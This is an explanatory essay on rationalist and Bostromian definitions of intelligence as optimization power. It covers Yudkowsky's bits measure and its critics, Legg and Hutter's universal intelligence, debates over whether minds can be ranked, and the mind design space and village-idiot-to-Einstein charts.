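# Intelligence as optimization power: how Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the rationalists rank minds above humans

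## What Yudkowsky and Bostrom mean by intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom treat intelligence as the ability to bring about the outcomes one prefers. On this view a beaver, a chess program and a physicist all have some intelligence, and the definition allows for minds with more of it than humans have. Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2009 he started LessWrong, the forum around which the rationalists gathered. They are a community of bloggers and researchers interested in clear reasoning and the future of AI. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide audience. *From Turing's Speculations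 to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on whether AI could destroy humanity, names the two as the leading figures of the field's second era.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom now disagree about whether to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a machine far more intelligent than people would kill everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building one to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 445*). Both assume that minds can be far more intelligent than ours, so both need an account of what "more intelligent" means.

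The AI researcher Shane Legg had collected 71 definitions of intelligence. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky (2008) dismissed the 53 that came from dictionaries and psychologists as "black boxes containing human parts". He wanted a definition that someone building a mind could use. He argued that an IQ test would help such a builder about as much as a "Fly-Q" test standardized on the average pigeon would have helped the Wright brothers. He made a similar objection to the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person. Anything indistinguishable from a bird can fly, but knowing this does not help anyone build an airplane. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) warned that human standards can make people overestimate simple machines, as when they say that a vending machine is "thinking" about their hot chocolate. People also underestimate the complexity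 of seeing and moving because they do both without effort.

### From prediction to bits

Yudkowsky began with a puzzle about prediction in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on at each junction, but he can predict before he gets in that it will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another district and every turn were different. People normally predict an outcome by working forward from the present, step by step. Yudkowsky can predict this one without knowing the steps because he knows what his friend wants and trusts the friend to plan a route and know the roads.

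Yudkowsky applies the same idea to chess. He plays too weakly to tell Garry Kasparov's moves from those of an ordinary grandmaster, so he would guess the same move for either player in a given position. His belief that Kasparov is the better player amounts to assigning more probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won.

Readers of the post raised two cases that are awkward for the definition. The first is a pinball, which bounces unpredictably but still ends up in the hole at the bottom. This is fairly easy to answer, because slopes and gravity explain the ball's path without a goal, and if someone blocks the hole, the ball does nothing to get around the obstacle. The second, a thermostat, is harder. Set to 20°C, it keeps the room at that temperature through changes of weather that nobody can foresee, and nobody can say in advance when the heating will switch on. This is a very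 simple kind of steering, so a definition based on steering has to include it.

The number came in *Measuring Optimization Power*, which Yudkowsky posted on 27 October 2008. It needs a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worst to best by the lights of the mind under study, and a baseline, which gives the probability each outcome would have if no optimizer were at work. Take the outcome that in fact occurred and call it x. Add up the baseline probabilities of x and of everything the mind likes at least as well. Then:

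**optimization power of x = −log₂ (baseline probability of an outcome at least as preferred as x)**

Suppose there are eight outcomes, equally likely at baseline, and the mind gets its second choice. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the probability of doing at least that well is 2/8 and the optimization power is 2 bits. Each extra bit halves this probability, so the first choice would have scored 3 bits. A one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20 bits, because halving 1 twenty times gives roughly one in a million. The worst outcome scores 0, since something at least that good was bound to happen.

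Yudkowsky takes logarithms because the raw odds soon become too large to work with. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

The score depends heavily on the baseline. If the mind's favorite among the eight outcomes would have come about half the time anyway, getting it counts as 1 bit instead of 3. The score depends just as much on the preference ordering. Any particular string of thirty coin flips has a chance of about one in a billion, so a mind that wanted exactly the string that came up would score 30 bits. To avoid inferring such a mind from every string, Yudkowsky says one should assume a mind with a goal only where naming the goal and the mind's power gives a shorter description of what happens. Naming that particular string as the goal takes as many words as reporting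 it, so there is no reason to assume a mind. The same rule applies to a coin that always lands heads, because "It always lands heads" covers the facts and a desire for heads adds nothing.

He did not think anyone could work out exact scores for most real problems. The measure is an ideal to aim at, like perfect probabilistic reasoning, and its formal faults become pressing only when someone tries to compare minds with different goals.

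### What "cross-domain" and "efficient" add

For Yudkowsky, a high score in bits is not enough for intelligence, which must also work across domains. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could steer chess games into very small targets but could do nothing else. Yudkowsky's next post, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, published on 28 October 2008, compares it to bees and beavers. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can build what the other builds. A person who watches both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure for strength.

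Breadth matters so much because a contest between minds rarely stays inside one domain. If the rules had allowed it, Kasparov could have kicked the computer off the table. That takes far less optimization than searching hundreds of millions of moves per second, but Deep Blue had no model of feet or tables and so no defense. A tiger can follow a man who runs and wait below the tree he climbs, but he can still kill it with poisoned meat. Yudkowsky does not claim that any mind could be general without limit. Mathematical results known as no-free-lunch theorems show that no method does well in every possible universe, and he describes the human domain as fairly simple processes in an orderly world.

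Yudkowsky added "efficient" because of natural selection. It works across many domains, having produced bees, beavers and humans, but it tests designs on living bodies over many generations, whereas an engineer can reject a bad design on paper. Yudkowsky argues that if human engineers had 3.85 billion years and as many experiments as evolution has run, their products would be far superior to biology. He therefore proposed dividing optimization power by the resources used to achieve it. A senior AI researcher had once suggested processing speed and memory to him as measures of a machine's intelligence, but this formula counts them as resources used.

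Luke Muehlhauser, who later directed MIRI, gave a more everyday reason for dividing optimization power by the resources used in *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* (2011). With ten billion dollars from Bill Gates, he could achieve far more of his goals in far more settings, but nobody would say he had become more intelligent.

### Hanson's objection about wealth and power

The economist Robin Hanson noticed this difficulty as soon as the measure appeared. He was Yudkowsky's main opponent in a long argument about how fast AI would advance, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In a comment under *Measuring Optimization Power*, Hanson pointed out that wealth and power also allow people to achieve unlikely goals, which raised the question of what distinguishes them from intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits in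 an arbitrary domain and that he would address the matter in the next day's post. There he divided optimization power by the resources used.

Another reader, commenting on *Belief in Intelligence*, had offered a useful way to distinguish intelligence from wealth. If a person is moved to new surroundings but is otherwise unchanged, their wealth will vary with the surroundings and their intelligence will not. The test works well for money in a bank but less well for a drug that sharpens thought, which could count as part of either the person or the surroundings. The commenter admitted that the boundary might then become a matter of convention.

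Hanson said that the division "makes little sense" and recommended what economists call a production function, which describes how a system's output on a task depends on its inputs and features. Yudkowsky partly conceded the point in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, where he gave an example that counted against his own measure. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing steps, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Dividing bits by steps gives both the same score, but he thought the second mind was probably much better designed. The arithmetic supports his judgment, since a target worth 80 bits is about a trillion times smaller than one worth 40, while a machine guessing at random would gain only one bit, on average, from doubling its guesses.

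He still thought that a production function didn't solve the hard part of the problem. Economists compare unlike inputs by their market prices, but no market prices a mind's memories against its processing speed. An outsider who sees a mind favor one over the other therefore can't tell whether it is allocating its resources well. But he called his own division "handwaving", and said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which only some pairs of minds have a definite rank. A mind that does better than another with the same resources ranks higher, but if it had more resources, there may be no way to rank the two. He had wanted a quantity, so this is a large concession, and it weakens any claim to have ranked all minds on a single scale.

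Patel (2026) raises the objection again in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, arguing that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He attributes political power mostly to authority and trust, which lead large numbers of people to cooperate, and only a little to clever scheming. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, though a country with many such inventors went on to build an empire.

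Dividing by resources reduces this problem, because Stalin's secret police and factories count as resources he used, but it doesn't settle how much of them to count. Stalin was not born in control of a state, and gaining control of one also took steering, so his rank depends on the date from which one starts counting. One commenter on the essay thought that machines would avoid the problem, because a single AI could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people and run as thousands of cooperating copies. That may be right, but it is a forecast about what developers will build and does not fix the definition.

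In clearer cases, no amount of wealth or authority could substitute for knowing what to do. *Three Notions of "Power"* (2024), a rationalist essay, describes how the dairy farmer Benjamin Jesty infected his wife and children with cowpox in 1774 to protect them from smallpox. Louis XV of France died of smallpox the same year.

### From efficiency to prediction and steering

In *What is Intelligence?* (2013), Muehlhauser made efficient cross-domain optimization MIRI's working definition of intelligence. He argued that people mostly want to know whether an AI can replace human workers or improve its own abilities, and that its performance matters more for this than whether it is conscious or how it calculates. He also welcomed the definition's breadth, quoting an earlier researcher who wanted one that would cover everything from thermostats and insects to Einstein.

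Muehlhauser defines optimization power more loosely than Yudkowsky, as an agent's general ability to achieve its goals, without a baseline or a measurement in bits. In a footnote, he suggests making the definition more precise by averaging performance over a standard set of goals and environments, giving more weight to those "relevant to our concerns", so that science would count for more than abstract painting. This makes sense for predicting how AI will affect human society, but it brings back some of the human standard that Yudkowsky wanted to remove, since a different species would presumably choose different weights.

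The wording had changed again by 2025, when *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* described intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it. Matthan (2025), in *Humans risk becoming tools in the hands of AI systems*, reports the definition in the same terms. Yudkowsky and Soares explain it more fully in an online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, where they compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but both are engines because they turn another form of energy into motion. In the same way, they argue, anything that does the work of predicting and steering counts as an intelligence.

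Predictions can be scored objectively by taking the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what then happened. Yudkowsky and Soares favor this rule because it rewards a predictor for reporting its true confidence, and because the total is the same whether one treats the color of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two. Good predictors who start from the same information tend to converge because they are all checked against the same reality.

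Steering, unlike prediction, can be judged only by someone who knows the goal. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled and want opposite results. To justify separating prediction from steering, the two men cite a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, it holds that an agent which pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had probabilities about the world and a separate scale of how much it values each result. The values are a free choice, so only the probabilities can be right or wrong.

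Yudkowsky used bits to measure steering in 2008, but in 2025 he and Soares use the logarithm to measure prediction and don't quantify steering. Breadth is also no longer part of the definition. Yudkowsky and Soares count the stock market as doing the work of prediction for share prices, and the chess program Stockfish as doing the work of steering on a chessboard, even though both are narrow.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of the book, calls the definition a "linguistic sleight of hand" that builds the conclusion into the premise. The objection is partly right. If intelligence includes steering the world, a machine much more intelligent than people can out-steer them by definition, with no evidence needed. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in effect that readers may use "intelligence" differently elsewhere as long as they follow what the book means by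 it. That is reasonable, but they still need evidence that the skills developers train into AI, such as writing code, will grow into the wider ability to get one's way in the world, which Patel doubts.

Rationalists have kept rephrasing the idea without changing it much. On LessWrong in 2025, one writer described the dangerous kind of ability as relentless, creative resourcefulness. A commenter replied that this sounded like MIRI's old definition. The writer agreed, and claimed only to have explained more of how that ability works.

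### Bostrom's superintelligence

Bostrom's concept of intelligence is close to Yudkowsky's. *The Superintelligent Will* uses the word to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which anticipates the 2025 formula by more than a decade. Bostrom also separates intelligence from goals. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting grains of sand. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who minds pain on every day except future Tuesdays. Bostrom allows that such a man may be irrational in some deeper sense and still be very good at getting what he wants.

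Bostrom departs from Yudkowsky in how he defines the top of the range. His 2014 book defines a superintelligence as any intellect that far outdoes human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest", whether through speed, numbers or quality of thought. Wilks (2019) quotes another wording from Bostrom, in which such intellects outperform "the best current human minds" across "many very general cognitive domains". Wilks, an AI researcher critical of Bostrom, notes that Bostrom admits the definition is vague. Wilks also explains that it has to mention many domains because computers have long beaten people at arithmetic and chess, and without that clause a pocket calculator would come close to qualifying.

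Bostrom's definition therefore sets a threshold based on human performance. It doesn't measure optimization in bits against a baseline. It also doesn't penalize waste, so he and Yudkowsky could rate the same machine differently. If a computer surpassed the best human experts at everything but used as much electricity as a large country, Bostrom would call it superintelligent. Yudkowsky's ratio of optimization power to resources used might place it below a good graduate student. Its raw optimization power would still be enormous, and that would matter more than its efficiency to anyone who had to compete with it.

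*Superintelligence* uses "optimization power" differently from Yudkowsky, who measures in bits how small a target a mind has hit. For Bostrom it is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, whether by human engineers or by the system itself. The rate of improvement equals this effort divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to being improved. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014), a LessWrong post by a reader who had followed up every reference in the book's index, complained that Bostrom defines the term nowhere else and called the definition empty.

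## Whether bits of optimization can rank different minds

Yudkowsky's bits of optimization make a poor common scale for minds. The observer has to choose the baseline, so different observers can rank the same minds differently. The score also depends on the preferences of the mind being measured, which makes it hard to compare minds that want different things.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), by Matt MacDermott and a co-author, compares several ways of measuring optimization. In reply, a reader described two buttons that take the same effort to press. One brings about the best possible world, as judged by whoever presses it, and the other produces a taco. Suppose the best possible world had a one-in-a-trillion chance of coming about by itself, and something at least as good as the taco had an even chance. Pressing the first button then scores about 40 bits, and pressing the second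 scores 1. The reader objected that the score depends only on the outcome and leaves out how hard it was to achieve.

A different baseline removes most of the gap. If the baseline is a person pressing one of the buttons at random, the best world has a probability of one half, so it scores 1 bit. The taco, as the worse of the two outcomes, scores 0. This seems a fairer comparison, but the result depends on what the observer counts as already in place. The reader had expected this answer and thought that finding the right baseline was "the entire problem". A taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, and anyone who can build that difference into the baseline already knows how difficult the task is, which is close to what the measure was meant to determine.

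In the same discussion, another participant described a robot that tidies a room. Its owner gives the room a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy without the robot, so the robot scores 11 bits. An owner who thought that outcome more likely would give the robot fewer bits. The participant suggested replacing the owner's beliefs with an experiment, setting up the same mess twice and adding the robot only once. This would work for household robots but not for politicians, because nobody can rerun a country's history without one of them.

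The observer also has to decide when to measure the outcome. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that a mind may let things get worse for a while to make them better later. It could score badly after one year and well after ten, and a preference ordering alone does not determine which date to use.

### Minds with different goals

The other difficulty is harder to fix with an experiment. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* asked about two identical machines that will pursue any goal their owner gives them. One gets an easy goal and reaches it, and the other gets an impossible goal and fails. The commenter asked whether a good measure should rate them equal, since they are the same machine, or rate the successful one higher, as Yudkowsky's measure does. The commenter concluded that one should only compare minds that have the same goal. This rule is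 sensible, but it would rule out most of the comparisons that interest Yudkowsky, who expects machines to have very different goals from people.

A participant in *How to measure optimisation power*, a rationalist forum thread, proposed getting around this by scoring each mind on every possible goal and keeping its best result. The participant then noticed that this method would assign everyone the goal of having the laws of physics hold, which everyone achieves perfectly. Yudkowsky's rule about short descriptions excludes such goals, but it only helps an observer decide whether to assume a goal at all. It provides no way to compare 20 bits toward one goal with 20 bits toward another.

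Two solutions can score the same number of bits but take very different amounts of skill to find. The same thread compares subtraction with a type of logic puzzle in which the solver must find true and false values that make a long formula true. One can choose a problem of each kind so that a random guess has the same chance of solving either, say one in 2^300, and both solutions then score 300 bits. A pocket calculator can do the subtraction, but nobody knows a method that solves every such puzzle quickly. The bits measure how rare a good answer is among all possible answers, which may have little to do with how hard it is to find.

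### More games and more electricity

Bits add up over independent tasks because the probabilities multiply. Suppose random play would beat a certain opponent once in 1,024 games. A chess program scores 10 bits for beating this opponent once and 1,000 bits for winning a hundred games in a row, even though it has not become any better at chess. A physicist who made a single discovery worth 30 bits would rank far below the program. Averaging over games solves the problem within chess, but no fact determines how many games of chess equal one discovery in physics.

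Yudkowsky's proposal to divide by the resources used has the same problem, because it does not specify a unit for them. Suppose two machines each achieve 40 bits. The first takes one hour and uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and the second takes ten hours and uses 10. The first machine is ten times better per hour, and the second is a hundred times better per kilowatt-hour. Counting computing steps could produce a third result. A buyer could choose between the machines using the price of electricity and the cost of a delay, but those depend on the buyer's situation rather than on the machines.

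Some participants in *How to measure optimisation power* doubted that one needs to divide at all. A critic had complained that, without division, exhaustive search gets a perfect score because it eventually finds the best option by trying them all. The reply was that if a machine will be smashed in a year and spends that year searching, it achieves nothing and scores 0. This is right as long as the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware, power supply and deadline. Neither an algorithm nor a mind has a score apart from such circumstances.

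### Counting how much the mind cares

A preference ordering records which outcomes a mind prefers but not by how much. Economists usually add this information with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The unit and the zero point are arbitrary, as with temperature. Expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. A natural change would be to base Yudkowsky's measure on utilities, so that just missing a wonderful outcome counts for more than barely avoiding a terrible one.

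MacDermott and his co-author tried this and found it surprisingly difficult. One of their early versions measured every utility relative to that of the worst outcome. They then noticed that adding a catastrophe to the list of outcomes, even one with no chance of happening, could push the score toward zero.

Later in 2023 they listed six requirements for a better measure. The score should change smoothly as probabilities and utilities change. It should not depend on the unit or zero point of utility. It should be zero if the mind leaves expected utility at the baseline level, and higher whenever expected utility is higher. The score of a gamble should be the average of the scores of its possible results. They proved that any measure meeting all six is just expected utility measured from the baseline in some chosen unit. The unit may depend on the baseline and the utilities in complicated ways,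 so a clever choice of unit could still be interesting, but they took the result as moderately strong evidence against that.

Yudkowsky's measure fails several of the six criteria, as one of their examples shows. Three outcomes are equally likely at baseline, and the agent values them at 0, 3 and 4. The worst outcome scores 0 bits. The middle one scores log₂(3/2), or about 0.58, because two of the three outcomes are at least that good. The best scores log₂ 3, or about 1.58. The agent can choose either the middle outcome for certain or an even chance of the worst or the best.

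| Plan | Expected utility | Expected bits (Yudkowsky) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.33 | 0.72 |
| A sure 3 | 3 | 0.58 |
| Even chance of 0 or 4 | 2 | 0.79 |

Bits rank the plans in exactly the wrong order. The gamble scores highest, though it leaves the agent worse off on average than doing nothing, and the sure 3, which is the best plan, scores lowest. This happens because rarer outcomes score more bits, and here the rare outcome is only slightly better than the middle one.

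Some rationalists do not consider this a fault. One reader of the proof observed that robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it may be harder than getting a menial job, even if the job pays more, and saw no reason for a measure of optimization to score the job higher. Alex Altair, who has worked on the mathematics of optimization, holds that optimization only means moving the world up an ordering, and that utilities matter only for agents that must choose between uncertain results. An ordering alone is a reasonable way to describe evolution, but nearly everything a person or an AI system does has an uncertain result. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* makes the same objection.

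Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who worked at MIRI, suggested a measure that gets the example right. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one set of probabilities is from another. A plan's score is the smallest change to the baseline probabilities that would have raised expected utility by as much as the plan does. The smallest change that matches the sure 3 shifts the baseline from a third each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, which comes to about 0.14 bits. If a plan lowers expected utility, its score is negative, and the size of the score is the smallest change that would bring expected utility back to its baseline level. The gamble scores about −0.02.

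Garrabrant's measure meets the first five requirements but not the sixth. The score of a gamble is not the average of the scores of its results, so one can score a plan but cannot add up what each outcome was worth. The measure is probably better than Yudkowsky's for judging how well an agent with known values is doing. But it still needs a baseline and the values of one particular mind, so it does not help compare minds that want different things.

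### Legg and Hutter's universal scale

The best-known rival avoids the problem of different goals by giving every mind the same ones. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is a program that sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. The goal is therefore part of the test. The score of an agent π is:

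**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ**

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, which never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

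The formula gives sensible results in easy cases. Deep Blue does very well in one fairly complicated environment and badly in nearly all the rest, so its score is very low. A crude learning program, which keeps a table of what it did and what reward followed, scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and always picks the action with the highest expected reward, gets the top score. No computer could run AIXI, and no one can calculate the scores exactly either, because K is not computable. Legg and Hutter didn't know where humans would rank. Much of the human brain is specialized for human senses, so they thought people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

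They also disagreed with Yudkowsky about efficiency. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

The measure's weakness is that the length of the shortest program depends on the language, which in this theory is a choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be small for simple machines and highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be large. They constructed reference machines that put nearly all the weight on one environment, where the agent stops receiving reward once it departs from a particular pattern of behavior. An agent that follows the pattern then scores close to the maximum,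 and the pattern can be anything a computer could carry out, including doing nothing. On another machine, AIXI scores close to zero because its first action leads to permanent failure. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

That conclusion, from one of the measure's inventors, is somewhat stronger than the proof supports. Leike and Hutter designed these machines to produce absurd results and call them unnatural. An ordinary programming language would probably not rank a rock above a physicist. But the measure lacks a principled way to decide which machines are natural. One could require that a short program translate between the chosen machine and a standard one, but someone would still have to choose the standard. An earlier attempt to find the simplest machines mathematically had also failed. The measure therefore replaces Yudkowsky's choice of baseline with a choice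 of reference machine, although this choice at least applies equally to every mind.

### Whether there is a single order at all

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks no choice of formula would help. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), he calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. He challenges the reader to rank animals as different as a horse, a parrot, an octopus and a blue whale. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly also expects engineering trade-offs, so that a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist.

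The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the argument more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They accept a definition close to Legg and Hutter's, but hold that there are too many possible goals and environments to combine into one number without arbitrary choices. If a system's intelligence is 3.56 under Model X, it will be very different under some equally plausible Model Y. Humans seem general to themselves because they usually test themselves on tasks that suit them. Almost any human plan would fail in the deep sea or interstellar space.

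François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, went further in a 2017 essay. He argued from the no-free-lunch theorems that there is no general intelligence, and that humans are specialized in being human just as octopuses are specialized in being octopuses. The AI researcher and Turing Award winner Yann LeCun took a similar position in December 2025, calling the concept senseless because it really refers to human-level intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

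Yudkowsky had answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The no free lunch theorems average over all possible problems, nearly all of which have no pattern to learn. The real world has a great deal of pattern, and some methods find more of it than others. Yudkowsky's example is predicting a coin. One program always gives heads a probability of 0.73. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the second program does almost as well as the first after a couple of hundred flips. If the true figure is 7%, the second soon does far better. But if the flips keep repeating heads, tails, tails, the probability from Laplace's rule only approaches one third, while a person sees the pattern and predicts every flip. An ideal reasoner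 that considered every possible program would find patterns that people miss.

This is a good answer to Chollet, and it gives "more general" a clear meaning. Yudkowsky calls the result an "informal ordering" that holds between large enough milestones. It works neatly because each predictor on the list can do nearly everything the previous one can, and more, which isn't true of Kelly's animals. The squirrel example is weaker than it looks, since a person with a notebook could keep track of several thousand acorns, and Yudkowsky makes a similar point about people learning to drive cars and fly airplanes. But nobody has an equally good argument for ranking the horse above or below the parrot.

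Some comparisons between minds still make sense even if intelligence has many dimensions. If one mind did better than another at every task, it would rank higher whatever weights anyone gave the tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess machines are narrower than people by "almost any plausible metric of narrowness". LeCun rejects the idea of general intelligence, but his own proposal also needs such comparisons. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, recommends aiming for AI that can learn to exceed humans "at anything important that we can do".

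But "every task" cannot be taken literally. Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. For any way of behaving, there is an environment that rewards it and punishes the alternative. One mind can therefore outrank another only on a limited set of tasks, which somebody has to choose. LeCun's group limits the set with the word "important", and Bostrom with "domains of interest".

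### Winning by leaving the domain

Yudkowsky also argues that minds can be ranked without a score. A broad mind can beat a narrow one by moving the contest outside the narrow mind's domain. Kasparov could beat a chess computer by kicking it over, and a man could beat a tiger by coming back with a tank. Yudkowsky adds that a single bit of optimization may be enough if it flips a switch that the narrower mind cannot flip back. This is persuasive, but it also means that total bits are a poor guide to who will win, since one bit in the right place can cancel out a brilliant game of chess.

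A participant in *How to measure optimisation power* proposed measuring optimization power by putting several optimizers in a room and seeing which one is left at the end. They added that this makes sense only if the ranking is robust, so that a mind with a much higher rank nearly always wins.

Ranking minds by who wins a contest is robust in some cases, but the result depends heavily on the setting. Yudkowsky admits that a tiger will probably eat a man thrown naked and unprepared into a pit. He answers that a falling rock can also kill a man, and that this does not make the rock more powerful. The same reply would exclude a virus that outlived everyone in the room. But excluding these cases requires deciding beforehand which winners count as minds, so the contest alone cannot rank minds. Yudkowsky also grants that between two equal intelligences, the one with more resources will usually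 win, which brings back Hanson's question about wealth. Kasparov defeats the computer partly because he has legs, and a program that understood tables perfectly but could not move would also end up on the floor.

Ranking minds by which one beats which may not produce a consistent order. In many games, one style of play tends to beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. Yudkowsky's argument does not rule this out for minds of roughly similar breadth. The argument is much stronger when the gap is large and both sides have time to prepare. It puts people above tigers and above Deep Blue, since a person can learn what either of them does and find a way around it. It gives no sensible way to rank the tiger against Deep Blue, since the tiger could easily destroy the computer but would not know that it had won anything.

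## Mind design space and the village idiot to Einstein chart

In 2008, Yudkowsky drew two pictures that place humans among other minds without any formula. One is a map of all possible minds, with every human inside a tiny dot. The other is a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein crowded near its left end. The pictures give fair reason to think that humans are nowhere near the limit of what a mind can be. But they are a poor guide to how quickly AI would go from the level of the dullest human to that of the brightest, and Yudkowsky has since admitted he got this wrong.

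### A dot in the space of minds

The map comes from *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008). Humans fill only a dot because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ much from one another. Yudkowsky draws an ellipse around the dot for "transhuman" minds, which might be much smarter than people but would still be people in some sense. A larger region holds whatever those minds could grow into, and the rest of the sphere holds minds too odd to belong even in that region. Natural selection lies outside the sphere because it optimizes without being a mind.

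Yudkowsky wanted to discourage people from asking what "AIs" will do, as if AIs were a single kind of thing. He thought two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. People and petunias at least share ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years.

He supports this with a counting argument. Roughly 2 to the trillionth power minds could be specified in a trillion bits or less. Any one of them could disprove the claim that all minds do X, or prove the claim that at least one does. Yudkowsky therefore advises against saying that all minds do something or that none do.

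This is a good warning to anyone who believes that every sufficiently intelligent machine will be kind, because they have to explain what rules out the exceptions. But a huge number of possible designs doesn't prove that an exception exists if each design has zero chance of being one. For example, no program, however long, can compute an uncomputable function. Also, nearly all trillion-bit strings don't describe anything that could think.

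The argument is even less informative about which minds people will build. Nearly all strings of five hundred letters are gibberish, but people mostly write strings made of words. Developers are similarly selective. They train today's leading models on enormous amounts of human writing and keep the ones people find useful, which may confine these models to a small part of the design space. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a later restatement with a billion yes-or-no design choices, allows for claims about what most minds are like. It adds that a developer who dislikes a common property may be able to find an unusual design without it. This version is more careful, but a property of most possible designs could still be rare among the machines people make.

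### From a map to a line

The map has no direction that represents greater intelligence, so a brilliant mind and a useless one can be equally far from the human dot. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky replaced the map with a line. He thought people picture intelligence as running from the village idiot to Einstein because they deal socially only with other humans. On his own chart, those two are side by side, a little to the right of the mouse and the chimp, and the line continues far beyond them.

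Yudkowsky argues partly from anatomy. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ at most by some genetic "engine tweaks". He thinks both differ far more in design from a chimp. He also argues that evolution shaped the human brain for hunting deer and arguing over the meat, long before science existed, and he compares Einstein's work in physics to building the fastest car ever made out of Jello. People need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. If an important insight takes five minutes, a scientist who is awake for sixteen hours a day has time for 5,760 of them a month, far more than anyone has.

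Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the chart at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein "should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky, who had admired Hofstadter since childhood, was speechless. He expected to find a Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet, that far to the right. He attributed the disagreement to having met such ideas in science fiction at twelve, and admitted that fiction is not evidence.

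Hofstadter's objection deserved a better answer, because a planet-sized computer could be far to the right of Einstein on the chart even if Einstein were far to the right of the village idiot. Yudkowsky was also comparing brain designs, whereas Hofstadter may have been comparing what Einstein and the village idiot could do. The gap in ability is large, since a thousand village idiots working together would not have discovered general relativity.

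The chart has no units, so readers have taken three claims from it: that human minds are similar in design, that minds could be far more intelligent than ours, and that AI will pass quickly through the human range of intelligence. Hardly anyone disputes that human brains are alike. The flaws of those brains are also good evidence that more intelligent minds are possible.

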